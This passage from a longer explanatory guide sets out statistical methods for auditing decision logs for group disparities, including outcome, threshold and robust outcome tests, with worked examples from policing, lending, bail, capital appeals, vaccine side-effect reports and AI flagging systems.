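The researchers describe their outside data as crude approximations. When they repeated the analysis by precinct, using census counts of residents, the corrected ratio was still almost always much larger than the uncorrected one. The exceptions show that residence can be a poor proxy for encounters. One exception, Central Park, has 25 recorded residents but many visitors.

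An organization with a full log already has the missing denominator. DWP's ratios for non-UK nationals relative to UK nationals were 2.27 for flags and 0.97 for refusals. Multiplying them gives 2.2, so a request from someone who was not a UK national was more than twice as likely to be flagged and refused. The 2.2 figure would be a causal risk ratio only if requests from the two groups were otherwise comparable.

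### Learning from the officers who arrest most

*Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force* (Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst, 2025) estimates the missing denominator from police records alone. It studies force during arrests in Chicago and Seattle, so arrests take the place of flags. Some officers arrest far more people than colleagues who work the same shifts in the same areas, and a larger share of their arrests are for less serious crimes. The people they arrest should therefore be more representative of everyone at risk of arrest than other officers' arrestees are.

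The researchers used records of about 2.2 million shifts worked by just under 5,000 officers. They calculated each officer's arrests per shift, adjusting for time and place, and examined how the racial makeup of arrestees changed as that rate rose. Overall, 56% of arrestees were Black. The share fell steadily among officers who made more arrests, reaching about 49% for arrests at the top 1% of arrest intensity. That 49% is their estimate of the Black share of potential arrestees, meaning everyone whom at least one officer would arrest.

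To correct the gap in force, let π be the Black share of potential arrestees, πₛ the Black share of actual arrestees, and w the rate of force against non-Black arrestees. Then

corrected gap = visible gap + [1 − π/(1 − π) × (1 − πₛ)/πₛ] × w

Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black people, and the rate for Black people was 0.55 percentage points higher. With π = 0.494 and πₛ = 0.562, the two fractions are 0.976 and 0.779, and their product is 0.76. The bracket is therefore 0.24, and multiplying it by 2.3% gives a correction of 0.55 percentage points. Adding this to the visible gap, also 0.55 points, gives a corrected gap of 1.1 points, twice the visible one.

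This has the same form as Knox and colleagues' formula, with 0.24 in place of ρ. Knox and colleagues took their value from other research, but Goncalves and colleagues estimated theirs from the behavior of the officers they were studying.

The method needs two assumptions. *Exogeneity* means that officers on the same assignment encounter the same potential arrestees. *Extremum-agent monotonicity* means that some officer would arrest everyone any other officer would arrest. Together, these assumptions limit how much officers' arrestees can differ. For example, an officer who makes 99% as many arrests as the most active officer must have almost the same share of Black arrestees. The researchers tested such limits and found no significant violation (p = 0.24 for race).

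The result is fairly robust. Different ways of identifying the most active officers and of allowing for measurement error give corrected gaps of roughly 0.8 to 1.6 points. If the pool were the whole population of the two cities, which is 28% Black, the corrected gap would be 2.2 points.

A bias that every officer shares is harder to detect. If no officer arrests white people for some minor offense, those people don't enter the pool, and the correction will be too small. The researchers report evidence against this concern. They also don't equate the corrected gap with discrimination, since arrests of Black and non-Black people may differ in other ways. Age, gender and type of offense account for about 30% of the corrected gap.

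The same idea could work for human flaggers, such as moderators who refer posts to a senior colleague. If moderators receive posts at random, an auditor could estimate the makeup of the wider pool from the referrals of the moderator who refers the most. Giving several moderators the same posts would show whether that moderator refers everything the others would.

An AI system with an adjustable threshold suits the method even better. Suppose a fraud model normally flags requests scoring above 80, and the organization applies a threshold of 60 to a random tenth of requests. Every request above 80 is also above 60, so monotonicity holds by construction, and random assignment guarantees exogeneity. If the minority makes up 56% of flags at the higher threshold and 49% at the lower one, the auditor can put those shares into the formula along with the refusal rates. However, the pool still depends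 on the model's scores. If the model gives innocent people from one group inflated scores, too many of them will appear above 60 as well as above 80, and the correction will miss part of the disparity.

### Varying two assumptions at once

The causal estimates for New York also assume that officers' encounters with the two groups are comparable to begin with. Leavitt and colleagues relax this assumption together with the one about stops. Their *sensitivity analysis* shows how wrong each assumption would have to be to change the conclusion.

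The analyst first assumes a level of discrimination in stops, then adds the encounters that are missing because of it. If officers make no white-only stops, the missing encounters are all with white civilians whom officers let pass. None of these involved force, so the analyst has to choose only how many to add. Suppose a patrol area has one minority stop and one white stop, both with force, so the gap in force rates is zero. If the analyst assumes that officers would stop only a minority civilian in at least half of the relevant encounters, the analyst adds two white encounters without force. The white rate of force falls from 100% to one third, and the gap rises to two thirds.

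Next, the analyst lets the odds that an encounter involves a minority civilian vary between encounters in the same context by a factor of up to Γ (gamma). At Γ = 1, the odds are the same in every encounter. At Γ = 1.5, one encounter could have a 50% chance of involving a minority civilian and another a 60% chance. The analyst then finds the pattern of odds that best explains the gap without discrimination in the use of force. In this pattern, the encounters most likely to involve minority civilians are also the most likely to lead to force regardless of who the civilian is. If the gap is still statistically significant under this pattern, it is significant under every other pattern that Γ allows.

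The steps have to come in this order because the number of missing encounters determines how many patterns are possible. The slight differences in whom officers meet, described earlier, that could explain New York's gap in force correspond to values of Γ just above 1. Unlike police departments, organizations that use reviewers can assign flagged cases to them at random, so that the harshest reviewers do not systematically receive more cases from one group.

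### The same driver under two races

An analyst can avoid some comparability problems by comparing people with themselves. Leavitt and colleagues point out that New York's stop records contain the race an officer perceived, and officers may perceive the same person differently. Police might record a driver they stop twice as white in one stop and Hispanic in the other. The analyst selects only such drivers and compares how often officers searched them under each label.

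Suppose 1,000 drivers were each stopped twice, and officers recorded each driver as white at one stop and Hispanic at the other. They searched 30 drivers at the stops recorded as white and 45 at the stops recorded as Hispanic, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. Lasting differences between drivers, such as upbringing or criminal history before both stops, cannot explain this gap because the drivers are the same.

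Differences between the two stops could still distort the comparison. For example, officers may be more likely to record a driver as Hispanic in certain neighborhoods, and may also search more cars there. Gaebler and colleagues note that a name on a license or a way of speaking can change an officer's impression of a driver's race. If officers record race after a search, what they learned during it may have influenced the label.

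The comparison also does not remove selection bias. If officers need less reason to stop a driver they take to be Hispanic, those stops will begin with weaker grounds for a search, and the gap will understate the bias. The comparison also covers only people whose race officers record inconsistently, and their experiences may differ from everyone else's. An auditor could try the same comparison where staff record group membership from their own impressions, as some of Michigan's child-protection investigators appear to have done. It would not work with DWP's equality questions, because claimants answer those themselves.

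## Tests that use what happens after the decision

Some decisions eventually show whether they were right. An officer who searches a car either finds contraband or does not, and a borrower who gets a loan either repays it or defaults. These outcomes give an auditor evidence about violations that does not come from the reviewer's verdict.

Researchers call a comparison of decision rates between groups a *benchmark test*. The observational parity test is a benchmark test restricted to flagged cases. An *outcome test* instead compares how often the decisions prove right. The economist Gary Becker proposed it, reasoning that biased decision-makers give something up to discriminate. A bank that holds Black applicants to a stricter standard turns away good customers, and the Black applicants it approves will be exceptionally creditworthy. If Black borrowers repay more often than white borrowers,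 an auditor has reason to suspect a double standard. For adverse decisions, a lower success rate suggests a double standard. If searches of minority drivers turn up contraband less often than searches of white drivers, officers are probably searching minority drivers on weaker suspicion.

The outcome test needs only the cases in which someone acted, not the number of people flagged or passed over. The *hit rate*, P(C = 1 | Y = 1), is the share of actions that prove justified, and an auditor can calculate it from a log of actions and their results. Unlike the parity test, the outcome test doesn't assume that violations are equally common in both groups. Becker argued that if one group is less creditworthy, an unbiased bank will approve fewer of its members, but those it approves should repay as often as approved borrowers from the other group.

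Many review processes, such as DWP's, produce no such result. In lending, the outcome exists only for approved applicants, a problem known as selective labels.

### Infra-marginality

*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) uses an imaginary bank to illustrate a flaw in Becker's argument. The bank lends to everyone who is at least 50% likely to repay, whatever their group. Approved borrowers from one group repay 71% of the time, and those from the other group 64%, because the first group has more applicants who are far above the 50% threshold. An outcome test would wrongly suggest that the bank holds the first group to a higher standard.

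The bank's standard determines the riskiest applicant it will accept, the *marginal* case. The repayment rate is an average over everyone the bank accepts, including applicants who were never in doubt. Statisticians call the error of inferring the standard from this average *infra-marginality*.

Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give a simpler case. Suppose white drivers are either 1% or 75% likely to carry contraband, Black drivers are either 1% or 50% likely, and officers can easily tell which drivers are which. Officers search anyone who is at least 10% likely to carry it. Their hit rate is 75% for white drivers and 50% for Black drivers. The lower rate for Black drivers looks like bias against them, although the officers ignore race.

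### Estimating the standard itself

Simoiu and colleagues propose a *threshold test*, which tries to estimate how suspicious officers must be before they search a driver. In their model, an officer who stops a driver sees some probability that the driver has contraband. The officer searches if that probability exceeds a threshold, which can differ by race and by police department, and the search finds contraband with that same probability. The researchers calculate the thresholds and the spreads of probabilities among stopped drivers that best account for the recorded search rates and hit rates.

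They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina between 2009 and 2014:

| Driver | Search rate | Hit rate | Estimated search threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The estimates suggest that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers. For Asian drivers, the hit rate alone would suggest bias, but the estimated threshold for searching them is close to that for white drivers.

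The two tests disagree most clearly in Raleigh. Officers there searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test therefore indicates bias against white drivers, while the threshold test indicates bias against Black drivers, because it estimates a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. The researchers suggest that more of the Black drivers had contraband in plain view, since stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on something suspicious an officer saw. Such easy cases would raise the hit rate without showing what threshold officers used. The researchers add that it is hard to be sure which test is right.

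The records contain too little information to determine the thresholds. For each race in each department, the model has three unknowns (the threshold, the average risk among stopped drivers, and how much that risk varies), but the data provide only the search rate and the hit rate. With four groups and 100 departments, that makes 1,200 unknowns and 800 known rates. The researchers assume that risk follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They also assume that each curve combines one effect for race and one for department, so that racial differences in risk follow the same pattern in every department. This reduces the unknowns to 606.

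Which group a test finds to be treated more harshly can depend on what the test assumes about the shape of the risk curves. Simoiu and colleagues give two invented scenarios in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, with hit rates of 39% and 44%. In one, the search thresholds are 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, so officers are harsher on red drivers. In the other, they are 30% and 25%, so officers are harsher on blue drivers. Both scenarios would produce identical records, so only an assumption about the curves could tell them apart.

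The North Carolina results held up in several checks. The racial gaps remained when the researchers let thresholds vary randomly from stop to stop, and when they counted only searches that required strong evidence. When they replaced race with the day of the week, the model showed little "discrimination", as it should. But a real gap in thresholds could have a cause other than discrimination. For instance, officers may search more readily when they suspect a more serious offense, and the records don't include the suspected offense.

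The test also covers only drivers whom officers had already stopped. Pierson (2020) adapted it to start from the whole population in *Assessing racial inequality in COVID-19 testing with Bayesian threshold tests*. She used counts of residents, tests and positive results in Indiana to estimate that minority residents generally needed a higher probability of infection than white residents of the same county to get a test. An organization with a full log could likewise start from all its cases.

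### Marginal cases and random assignment

Another solution is to compare only the marginal cases. Logs do not mark these, but an auditor can find them if the organization assigns cases to reviewers at random. Each reviewer then gets a similar mix, so if one acts more often than another, the extra actions fall on cases that the more lenient reviewer would have let go. In this invented example, each reviewer sees 100 flagged cases from each group:

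| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient reviewer: actions | 50, of which 40 justified | 40, of which 32 justified |
| Strict reviewer: actions | 60, of which 43 justified | 50, of which 37 justified |
| Extra actions | 10, of which 3 justified | 10, of which 5 justified |
| Hit rate among extra actions | 30% | 50% |

The lenient reviewer's hit rate is 80% for both groups, and the strict reviewer's is 72% for group A and 74% for group B, so an ordinary outcome test would show almost no disparity. But among the cases where only the strict reviewer acts, the hit rate is 30% for group A and 50% for group B, which suggests that reviewers act against members of group A on weaker grounds. The calculation assumes that the strict reviewer acts in every case where the lenient one would.

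Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) used this approach to study American bail judges, comparing the misconduct of marginally released Black and white defendants. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, object that even perfect knowledge of the marginal cases may not reveal bias. A judge weighs the risk of misconduct against the harm of detention, such as the loss of a job. Suppose a judge releases employed defendants with a risk of up to 40% and unemployed defendants with a risk of up to 20%. If most of the marginal white defendants have jobs and most of the marginal Black defendants do not, the marginal white defendants will commit more misconduct. The test would then indicate bias against Black defendants, although race played no part in the judge's rule.

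Canay and colleagues prove that the marginal test can also miss real bias or get its direction wrong, even when the unrecorded characteristics that sway the judge are unrelated to race. The test is valid if a judge's cutoff depends only on race and on facts the analyst also has. Even then, a gap between cutoffs could come from prejudice, mistaken predictions or some other aim the judge has.

This criticism matters less when reviewers have a single written standard, such as "refuse if fraud is more likely than not", than when they may also consider hardship.

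Police do not meet drivers at random, so the marginal test is harder to apply to traffic searches. *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches* (Shea, 2023) instead examines each officer separately and uses the setting of a stop, such as the hour. The method assumes that the setting changes which drivers the officer stops, but not the officer's willingness to search a driver of a given race and risk. An officer is biased if no single pattern of willingness could have produced the officer's results for both white and minority drivers. The method allows for selective stops and for bias that varies with the driver's risk. Shea found evidence of bias in six of the 50 Nashville officers who made the most searches.

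When two stages both assign cases more or less at random, researchers can also work out how much each stage contributes to a disparity. Baron, Doyle and colleagues did this for hotline screeners and investigators in child protection in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (2023). Calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. The screeners accounted for up to 19% of this disparity and the investigators for the rest.

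### Combining two flawed tests

Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test, the *robust outcome test*, which requires neither random assignment nor details about individuals. It combines the benchmark and outcome tests and is inconclusive unless both indicate bias against the same group. In lending, the test indicates that a bank discriminates against a group if it approves that group's applicants less often and the borrowers it approves repay more often. For an adverse action, the test indicates that reviewers are harsher on a group if they act against its members more often and those actions prove justified less often.

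The guarantee depends on an assumption called the *monotone likelihood ratio property*. A case's risk is the true probability of a violation, given everything the reviewer knows. The property holds if group A's share of cases only rises, or only falls, as risk increases, so it fails if group A is most common at both ends of the risk range, or in the middle.

Given this property, reviewers who used the same threshold for everyone would act against the group with the higher overall violation rate at least as often as against the other group. Their hit rate would also be at least as high for that group.

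The proof, like that of the parity test, is by contradiction. Suppose group B has a higher action rate and a lower hit rate in the log, but reviewers' threshold for B is no lower than for A.

- If B is the lower-risk group, reviewers using A's threshold for both groups would act against B no more often than against A. Raising B's threshold can only reduce the number of actions. B's action rate therefore cannot be higher, which contradicts the log.
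- If B is the higher-risk group, reviewers using A's threshold for both groups would have at least as high a hit rate for B as for A. Raising B's threshold removes the least risky cases, which can only increase the hit rate. B's hit rate therefore cannot be lower, which also contradicts the log.

Reviewers must therefore be using a lower threshold for B. The auditor doesn't need to know which group has the higher violation rate, because one of the two tests is right in either case. With a limited number of cases, both gaps must also be larger than chance would explain. Gaebler and Goel suggest calculating a one-sided p-value for each gap and using the larger.

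Gaebler and Goel extend the proof from decision-makers who follow a strict cutoff to those whose chance of acting rises gradually with risk, as long as they are similarly sensitive to risk in both groups.

In the second of Simoiu and colleagues' invented scenarios, the main assumption fails. Officers searched red drivers more often and with less success, so the robust test would indicate bias against red drivers, even though the officers were harsher on blue drivers. The test is wrong here because officers could tell guilty from innocent more easily among blue drivers, whose risks were more spread out. Such a difference could arise in practice if, for example, innocent members of one group expect mistreatment and act nervously, which makes them harder to distinguish from the guilty.

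### How well the assumption holds

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption in four areas, comparing Black and Hispanic people with white people in each:

| Decision | Risk the researchers estimated | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Loans from an online platform | Default | 130,000 applicants |
| Bail in Broward County, Florida | Rearrest within two years | About 11,000 defendants |
| Police searches in New York | Carrying a weapon | About 1.1 million stops |
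| Law school admission | Passing the bar exam | About 23,000 students |

The share of each group rose or fell fairly steadily with risk in all four. The match was not exact, so the researchers used the estimated risks to simulate decisions under many combinations of thresholds for the two groups. When the robust test was conclusive, it was almost always correct. The ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that the simulated decision-makers favored.

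These checks are encouraging but have the same gaps as the records they use. The lending model was trained on data from people who had received loans, and the researchers had to infer applicants' race from names and addresses. The simulations also showed that the robust test often misses small or moderate discrimination when violation rates differ greatly between groups, so an inconclusive result doesn't rule out discrimination. The test also doesn't estimate how large any bias is.

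The researchers then examined 2.8 million police stops made in 2022 by 56 California agencies. They compared how often officers searched people they stopped and how often those searches found contraband. The robust test indicated discrimination against Black people by 33 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32, and nearly all its other results were inconclusive. The outcome test alone indicated that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people when compared with Black people, which the researchers consider hard to reconcile with earlier research. Officers recorded many details only when they made a search, so the researchers could not check the assumption in these data and relied on the pattern in New York.

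The test also requires reliable outcome data. Whether a search found contraband is fairly clear, but other outcomes are only proxies for what decision-makers care about. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), a study of peer review, uses later scholarly outcomes as proxies for a paper's quality. It also adjusts acceptance rates for reviewers' scores and other factors, whereas the proof covers unadjusted rates. Partly for these reasons, it describes its design as inspired by the robust test and does not claim the full guarantee.

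### Does the robust test work in a review log?

Gaebler and Goel studied searches rather than stops partly because the people who could be searched are a well-defined pool, everyone officers stopped. The flagged cases in a review log are a similar pool. But the assumption about risk must then hold among flagged cases, and the flagging system affects which cases those are.

A common flagging threshold causes no problem. Gaebler and Goel's proof includes the result that the property survives when an analyst restricts both groups to the same range of risk. More generally, at any level of risk,

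odds that a flagged case is from A = odds that any case is from A × (A's chance of a flag / B's chance of a flag)

If the ratio in brackets is the same at every level of risk, the odds among flagged cases rise or fall just as they did before, even if the system flags A twice as often as B throughout. The robust test would then still be valid for reviewers, but it would not detect the unequal flagging.

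The assumption can fail if the ratio varies with risk. Suppose each group has 100 people, and reviewers act on any flagged case with a risk of at least 0.5, regardless of group. The system flags everyone in group A, but only the members of group B whose risk is at least 0.5.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk 0.2 | 40, all flagged | 50, none flagged |
| People at risk 0.6 | 20, all flagged | 25, all flagged |
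| People at risk 0.9 | 40, all flagged | 25, all flagged |
| Action rate among flagged | 60% | 100% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 75% |

Reviewers act against 60 of the 100 flagged people in group A, and can expect 12 + 36 = 48 of them to be violators. They act against all 50 flagged people in group B, and can expect 15 + 22.5 = 37.5 to be violators. Group B has the higher action rate and the lower hit rate, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that reviewers are harsher on B. Reviewers use the same standard for everyone, and the only unequal treatment is that low-risk members of A have to go through a review.

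Before flagging, group A's share of the cases was 44% at the two lower levels of risk and 62% at the highest, so the assumption held. Among flagged cases, A's share is 100% at the lowest level, 44% at the middle level and 62% at the highest. The assumption fails here because it rules out a share that falls and then rises. If the system had flagged 5 of the 50 low-risk members of B, B's action rate would be 91%, and the auditor would still reach the same wrong verdict.

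An auditor with the full log would avoid the mistake. Among all 100 people in each group, the action rates are 60% for A and 50% for B. Group A now has both the higher action rate and the higher hit rate, so the test is inconclusive, which is the correct result when reviewers are fair.

The same flagging can also hide real bias. If reviewers acted against every flagged member of A, including the 40 at low risk, A's action rate would be 100% and its hit rate 56%. With the review log, the auditor would see equal action rates and reach no verdict. With the full log, the auditor would see that the other group had an action rate of 50% and a hit rate of 75%, and would correctly conclude that reviewers were harsher on A.

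Applying the same cutoff to every group's scores does not rule out this problem, because an AI system's score may differ from the risk that reviewers could estimate from everything they know. If one group's scores are inflated, a common cutoff amounts to a lower risk threshold for that group.

### Reversal on appeal

When no later outcome shows whether a decision was right, an auditor might treat a successful appeal as evidence that it was wrong. Alesina and La Ferrara (2014) did this for American death sentences in *A Test of Racial Bias in Capital Sentencing*. They assume that trial courts weigh the risk of convicting an innocent person against the risk of freeing a guilty one. If the courts are unbiased, the error rate among defendants of one race should not depend on the victim's race.

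The study covers all capital appeals with final decisions between 1973 and 1995. Higher courts found errors more often when a minority defendant had killed a white victim than when the victim was also from a minority. Alesina and La Ferrara estimate the difference at 3 percentage points on direct appeal, the first stage, and 9 points in habeas corpus, the last stage, in which a prisoner challenges the legality of the detention. The pattern for white defendants was the reverse but was not statistically significant. The bias appeared only in Southern states.

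The setting is unusually favorable because death sentences go to appeal automatically, according to The Root's *Study*, a news account of the research. The first-stage figures therefore do not depend on which defendants choose to appeal. The research relies on the assumption that higher courts can only improve on the accuracy of the original sentence. Higher courts that shared some of the trial courts' bias would leave some of the errors in place. Infra-marginality is also a concern, because a court that applied one standard to all defendants could still make more errors in a group with more doubtful cases.

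In most other settings, people decide whether to appeal, and this can distort the comparison in either direction. Suppose reviewers act against 400 people in each of two groups, and 100 of each 400 are innocent. An appeals panel reaches the right decision in every case it hears. In group A, half of the innocent people and half of the others appeal. In group B, only 20 of the 100 innocent people appeal, along with 20 of the 300 others.

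| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 200 | 40 |
| Reversals | 50 | 20 |
| Reversals per appeal | 25% | 50% |
| Reversals per action | 12.5% | 5% |
| Actual error rate | 25% | 25% |

An auditor who divides reversals by appeals would conclude that reviewers make twice as many mistakes about group B, but dividing reversals by actions would point to more than twice as many about group A. The appeal figures that social media platforms publish have the same weakness, since users choose whether to contest a removal. An auditor who knew how often innocent people in each group appeal could correct for the difference, but estimating that would require finding the innocent people who never appealed.

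## Logs that hold only reports or confirmed cases

An action log, such as the European Union's public database of moderation decisions, omits cleared cases, so an auditor cannot use it to calculate Δ(u) or even determine its sign. In the earlier over-flagging example, an action log would list 168 people from the majority and 216 from the minority. The system flagged 240 people from the majority and 400 from the minority, so the action rates were 70% and 54%, and Δ was +0.16. The log would be the same if the system had flagged only 240 people from the minority, but that group's action rate would then be 90%, and Δ would be −0.20.

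A well-known study of American police shootings ran into this problem. In 2019, Johnson, Cesario and three colleagues published an analysis of people whom police had fatally shot. They concluded that white officers were no more likely than nonwhite officers to shoot minority civilians. Knox and Mummolo, in *Making inferences about racial disparities in police violence*, objected that every case in the data was a shooting. Such a file shows what share of the people shot belonged to a minority, but not how likely a minority civilian was to be shot. Bayes' rule connects the two. For encounters with officers of one race,

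P(shot | minority) = P(minority | shot) × P(shot) / P(minority)

The study had data only on the first term on the right. It lacked the share of encounters that ended in a shooting and the share that involved minority civilians. Controlling for local crime rates does not supply either figure.

Cesario and Johnson (2020), in *Statement on the retraction of “Officer characteristics and racial disparities”*, accepted that they had carelessly described what the data could show. They asked the journal to retract the article because commentators kept misusing it, though they still considered their methods valid for the narrower question of who was shot.

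### What a population count adds

An auditor can combine an action log with an outside count of everyone the process could have affected, such as all residents or all account holders. Dividing actions by people gives the action rate for the whole group, which is the product of two rates:

P(Y = 1 | D, U = u) = P(R = 1 | D, U = u) × P(Y = 1 | R = 1, D, U = u)

If violations are equally common in both groups and both parities hold, each of these rates is the same for both groups, so the population rates must match too. A gap in population rates is therefore evidence against the same hypothesis that Δ(u) tests. But the two comparisons can disagree, as variations on the worked example show:

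| How the groups differ | Action rate among flagged (majority, minority) | Δ | Actions per 1,000 people (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags three times as many minority innocents | 70%, 54% | +0.16 | 168, 216 |
| The same, but reviewers clear all the extra innocents | 70%, 42% | +0.28 | 168, 168 |
| System flags everyone in the minority twice as often | 70%, 70% | 0 | 84, 168 |
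| Equal treatment, but more violators in the minority | 70%, 76% | −0.06 | 168, 237 |

The population comparison measures how much action each group experiences, whatever the reason. It correctly shows that the minority is worse off when the system over-flags its innocent members, and it detects the doubled flag rate that Δ misses. But if reviewers clear all the additional innocent people it flags, the population comparison shows no gap, even though 160 more innocent people per 1,000 are reviewed. It also does worse than Δ when violation rates differ. In the last row, everyone receives equal treatment, but the minority's action rate is 41% higher than the majority's across the population and only 9% higher among flagged people.

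*Racial and ethnic disparities in fatal police shootings* (Neil, Bushway and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a population count can change a comparison between groups. It uses a *Washington Post* database of fatal police shootings from 2015 to 2020, which includes 2,770 white people and 1,430 Black people, almost twice as many white people. When the deaths are divided by census population, the six-year rates are 1.40 per 100,000 white residents and 3.54 per 100,000 Black residents, so the Black rate was about 2.5 times as high.

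Researchers disagree about whether residents are the right denominator. According to Cesario and Johnson, studies generally find that police shoot more Black Americans than their share of the population would suggest. They report that most studies find no such excess relative to estimates of who commits violent crime, at least for the 90% to 95% of fatal shootings in which the person shot was an immediate threat. If groups differ in violent behavior, using residents as the denominator can make that difference look like police bias. Crime figures avoid this problem, but those based on arrests also reflect whom police chose to arrest. Arrests biased against Black people would inflate their denominator and make shootings look fairer than they were.

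The measured disparity also depends on which action the log records. *Factors associated with police shooting mortality* (Nix and Shjarback, 2021) examined four states that publish data on people whom police shot and injured or killed. Of these people, 45% survived, and the disparity between Black and white people was larger in nonfatal shootings than in fatal ones. In those states, a log of deaths would therefore understate the racial gap in shootings.

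### Reports from people who say they were harmed

Some logs come from the people a system affects rather than from the organization that runs it. For example, an applicant who believes a bank wrongly refused them a loan might submit a complaint. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes using such reports to find groups that a system harms unusually often.

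Their test requires the makeup of the *reference population*, which is everyone who could have been harmed, such as all loan applicants. Let μ⁰ be a group's share of that population and μ its share of reports in the long run. The administrator of the database chooses a factor β and tests whether

μ > βμ⁰

If a group makes up 10% of applicants and β is set to 2, the administrator tests whether the group accounts for more than 20% of reports. Groups can overlap, so the administrator can test women, people over 65, and women over 65 at the same time.

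Reports arrive one by one, and the administrator will want to check the results as they come in. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every report would eventually produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues therefore use *sequential tests*, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the administrator checks.

One of their tests works like a series of bets. For each group, the administrator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets part of it that the next report will come from the group. Each report multiplies the stake by

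1 + λ(x − βμ⁰)

Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, between 0 and 1, which the method adjusts based on earlier reports. With βμ⁰ at 20% and λ at 0.5, a report from the group multiplies the stake by 1.4, and any other report multiplies it by 0.9. If exactly 20% of reports come from the group, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake is not expected to grow. If half of the reports come from the group, the stake typically grows by 26% with every two reports.

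When the group is not overrepresented, the chance that the stake ever reaches a level K is at most 1/K (Ville's inequality). An administrator who tests 29 groups and accepts a 10% chance of any false alarm therefore waits until a stake reaches 290 (29 / 0.1). This is the same correction as dividing the error rate by the number of police precincts. In the example, it raises the typical wait from about 20 reports to about 50. In the researchers' experiments with real data, it caused only a fairly small delay.

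### When one group reports more readily

These guarantees concern only who reports, so the administrator needs a further assumption to draw conclusions about harm. The connection is

share of reports / share of population = relative risk × relative reporting

*Relative risk* is the group's rate of harm divided by the whole population's rate. *Relative reporting* is the group's number of reports per case of harm divided by the same figure for the whole population. If relative reporting is at most b, an alarm at β means the group's relative risk is at least β/b. For example, if no group reports more than 1.25 times as readily as average, an alarm at β = 1.75 means the group suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average.

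The condition sets only an upper limit on reporting. If a group under-reports, the test may never raise an alarm, and if it does, the group's true relative risk is even higher than the alarm indicates.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and the system harms 100 people in each. In A, 40% of the harmed people report it, compared with 20% in B, and nobody else reports anything. The database receives 40 reports from A and 20 from B. A accounts for half the population but two thirds of the reports, so it is overrepresented by a factor of 1.33. A test with β = 1.2 will eventually raise an alarm about A even though the system harms both groups equally, and collecting more reports makes this mistake more likely.

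An administrator who knew about the difference in reporting could raise β to 1.2 × 1.33 = 1.6, so an alarm would require a true relative risk of at least 1.2. The adjustment is 1.33 rather than 2 because A's own reports raise the average. If A made up 10% of the population, the adjustment would be 1.82.

Unequal reporting can also hide harm. If the system harmed 200 people in B and 100 in A, each group would send 40 reports and the test would show no disparity.

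To estimate a group's actual rate of harm, rather than compare it with the average, an administrator needs to know more. Suppose that harmed members of the group report at g₁ times the population's overall reporting rate, and unharmed members report at g₀ times that rate, with g₁ larger. An alarm at β then implies that the system harmed at least this share of the group:

(β − g₀) / (g₁ − g₀)

With β = 1.5, g₁ = 2 and g₀ = 1, the answer is half the group. If β is greater than g₀, mistaken reports alone cannot explain the alarm.

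### Results for vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried their tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid vaccination, using VAERS, the US government's database of suspected vaccine side effects. They tested 29 groups defined by age and sex, accepting a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. They assumed that no group sends mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate, so they started with β = 2. They also tried two simpler tests that count each group's reports: an exact version, whose guarantee holds however few reports there are, and an approximate version, whose guarantee holds only in the long run.

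| Reports received before an alarm (date in 2021) | Men aged 18–29 | Boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Betting test, β = 2 | 61 (March 23) | 241 (May 8) |
| Exact counting test, β = 2 | 69 (March 28) | 530 (May 30) |
| Approximate counting test, β = 2 | 34 (February 22) | 256 (May 10) |
| Betting test, β = 3 | 80 (April 5) | 302 (May 15) |

Regulators did not authorize the vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 until May. Studies confirming that young men faced the greatest risk came later, so the tests might have identified the pattern sooner. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that an administrator at the time could have learned this from early case studies. Those case studies might have prompted doctors to look for myocarditis in young men, which would have raised that group's reporting relative to other groups.

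The mortgage experiment used real decisions but simulated reports. It covered about 183,000 applicants whom three large American lenders refused in 2019. The researchers defined harm as the refusal of an applicant with a healthy ratio of debt to income, and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. A healthy ratio doesn't prove that a refusal was wrong, since lenders consider other factors too. To see how reporting behavior affects the test, the researchers simulated three patterns, each with 100 random orderings of the reports. These are the averages for the betting test:

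| Who reports | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk | Reports before first alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy ratios | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly applicants with poor ratios | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The first group that the test identified suffered more harm than average, even when most reports came from people who did not meet the definition of harm. The theory does not guarantee this result. When mostly applicants with poor ratios reported, one group's relative reporting reached 2.7, so an alarm at β = 1.8 guaranteed only that the relative risk was at least 1.8/2.7, or 0.67. An administrator with only the reports could not have ruled out that the group was harmed less than average. With the same reporting pattern and β = 1.6, the approximate counting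 test raised its first alarm after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it identified had an average true relative risk of only 1.05.

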